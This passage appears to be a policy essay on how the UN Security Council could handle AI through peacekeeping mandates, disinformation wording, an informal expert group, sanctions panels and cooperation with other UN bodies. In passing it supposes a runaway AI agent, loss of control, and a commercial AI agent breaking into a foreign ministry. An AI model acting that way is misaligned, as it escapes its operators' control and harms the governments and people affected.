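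Morocco has suggested a more ambitious approach, similar to resolution 1540, for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. This would be much harder to draft. The leading AI developers are non-state actors too, so the Council would have to define which ones it meant. It would also have to decide how to treat models that anyone can download, which China wants to encourage.

In peacekeeping, the easiest argument to make is that false information endangers UN staff. In July 2022, hostility towards the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo led to violent protests in which civilians and peacekeepers died, and the mission had to keep about 400 vehicles off the roads. In 2024, 44 per cent of personnel in the four largest missions reported a visible increase in harmful content. Security Council Report, which gives these figures, does not attribute the violence to AI.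 The figures do show that false stories can be dangerous, so easier ways of producing them are worth watching.

Members are more suspicious of missions using AI themselves. UN staff in Cyprus and the Central African Republic are developing AI agents to search records and analyse information, and did not need new mandates to begin. But China has said that missions should consult host countries before using surveillance technology, and Russia objects that the Council is encroaching on the work of the General Assembly's peacekeeping committee. A sponsor should therefore start with protecting peacekeepers from forgeries and leave out surveillance.

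It should also start with mandates that France drafts, such as the one for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, due for renewal by 20 December 2026. The United States drafts the mandates for South Sudan and Abyei, where it has already tried to remove climate wording. Wording on information has also changed in South Sudan, where the Council asked parties in 2024 to refrain from "misinformation and disinformation campaigns" and in 2025 from spreading "false and falsified information". The newer phrase covers AI forgeries, so if the country drafting a mandate objects to mentioning AI, describing the conduct may achieve the same result.

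Renewing a mission's mandate requires nine votes and no veto, and opponents rarely veto a renewal over one sentence. For a terrorism statement, the sponsor needs all fifteen members to agree, but China has repeatedly asked the Council to act against terrorists who misuse AI. The sponsor could measure success by how quickly missions detect and rebut forgeries, and by whether sanctions investigators identify who supplies AI services to banned groups.

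AI wording in mandates would not affect how a company in California tests its next model. The Council's response to HIV in 2000 had the same limitation, when it found it easier to agree on training peacekeepers than on treating the millions of other people with HIV.

### The reforms on offer

In March 2026, Security Council Report recommended an informal expert group on technology, which members could start without a Council decision. Such a group first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues. It could use as a model the informal group on protecting civilians, which the United Kingdom started in 2009. That group usually meets shortly before the Council renews a mandate and hears from UN specialists but does not negotiate, so diplomats get the information when they can use it. The technology group would probably achieve more by meeting before mandate renewals than by holding general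 discussions of AI. It may also need help from UN staff, which China and Russia opposed for the climate group.

Security Council Report also proposed that the UN Secretariat keep a record of agreed wording on technology, like the one on protecting civilians that UN humanitarian officials first compiled in 2002. Diplomats could then reuse phrases that members had already accepted, which is usually easier than negotiating new ones. Security Council Report's preliminary version quotes Council texts from 2001 to 2025, and none of the quoted passages contains the words "artificial intelligence". It also includes the draft resolution on North Korea that China and Russia vetoed in 2022, marked as a draft. An official record should leave out the vetoed text, because including it would give opponents a reason to distrust the rest.

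A third proposal is for interested members to make joint pledges and pass them on to their successors. Ireland, Kenya and Mexico did this for women, peace and security in 2021, and more than 20 current and former Council members eventually joined. This would be particularly useful for AI now, because three of the six most likely supporters are about to leave the Council.

The Center on International Cooperation at New York University named five gaps in September 2026. It wants the Council to adapt its existing tools because the permanent members would not agree on new ones. The table matches each gap with the most practical remedy.

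| Gap | Practical remedy | Council consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| No structured access to technical expertise | The expert group regularly hears from the UN scientific panel | None |
| AI missing from many country discussions | Penholders add it where it matters | Nine votes and no veto at each renewal |
| Difficulty establishing who is responsible | Technical specialists join existing sanctions panels | Usually none, unless the panel's mandate has to change |
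| Uncertainty about when AI is a threat to the peace under Article 39 | Members decide case by case | Nine votes and no veto |
| Slow use of AI in the Council's own work | UN staff test tools and report the results | None for small trials |

Besides forming the expert group, members have begun to address the last of these gaps with an informal interactive dialogue on 2 September 2026 about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. Responsibility is the hardest gap to address, because a veto can end even a good panel's mandate, as happened to the North Korea experts in 2024.

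The Center's proposal to clarify how AI relates to Article 39 is less convincing. A general definition of when AI threatens peace would alarm governments that already fear sanctions, and the Council has never needed one. Its finding on Ebola covered a single outbreak on one continent, and it could make a similarly specific finding after a serious AI attack.

### Whether to use the Council at all

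Some governments would prefer to keep AI out of the Council. Brazil said in 2023 that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents, but warned against turning AI into a security issue by concentrating the discussion there. Taking up AI in the Council could harden the rivalry between the United States and China. Both countries used the September meeting to criticise each other's approach, and a veto would leave a permanent record of the split.

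The two countries would compete over AI whether or not the Council discussed it, and an expert group gives them nothing to veto. If one of them mistook a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, other Council members could reduce the danger by persuading it to wait for evidence. But the objection is a good reason not to force a vote on a general text.

The Council also excludes most of the governments that care about AI. In the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Council's fifteen members have a poor claim to write rules for all of these governments, but a better one to decide what the Council's own missions and sanctions investigators do, since no other UN body can change their instructions.

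The complaint that the Council would duplicate other UN work is more complicated. The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal with civilian AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes separate work on military uses, including informal exchanges that the General Assembly agreed to hold in 2026. A commercial AI agent that breaks into a foreign ministry does not fit neatly into either category, so there is some room for the Council to act. But the Council does not need its own scientific inquiry, because the panel has already examined the Hugging Face attack, and a general resolution on testing standards would largely repeat the Dialogue's work.

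The UN's handling of small arms offers a workable way to divide labour between the Assembly and the Council. The Assembly convened the 2001 conference that agreed a global programme against illegal trading in small arms, while the Council enforced arms embargoes in particular wars. The Council did plenty of practical work on small arms before it adopted its first general resolution on them in 2013, fourteen years after its first debate on the subject.

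The United States and China also have their own narrow agreement on AI incidents. The Council should not interfere with it, because two governments can warn each other privately within hours and might be less frank if they expected a public meeting to follow. But a bilateral agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone will tell Australia, or a country whose hospitals have stopped working, what happened, so those governments still need somewhere to ask.

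A last objection is that Council meetings can take up time and attention that would do more good elsewhere. A government worried mainly about loss of control may achieve more by pressing for laws in the countries where companies build the most advanced systems. This is a good reason for ministers to focus on those laws and leave the mandate wording to the diplomats who negotiate the renewals anyway.
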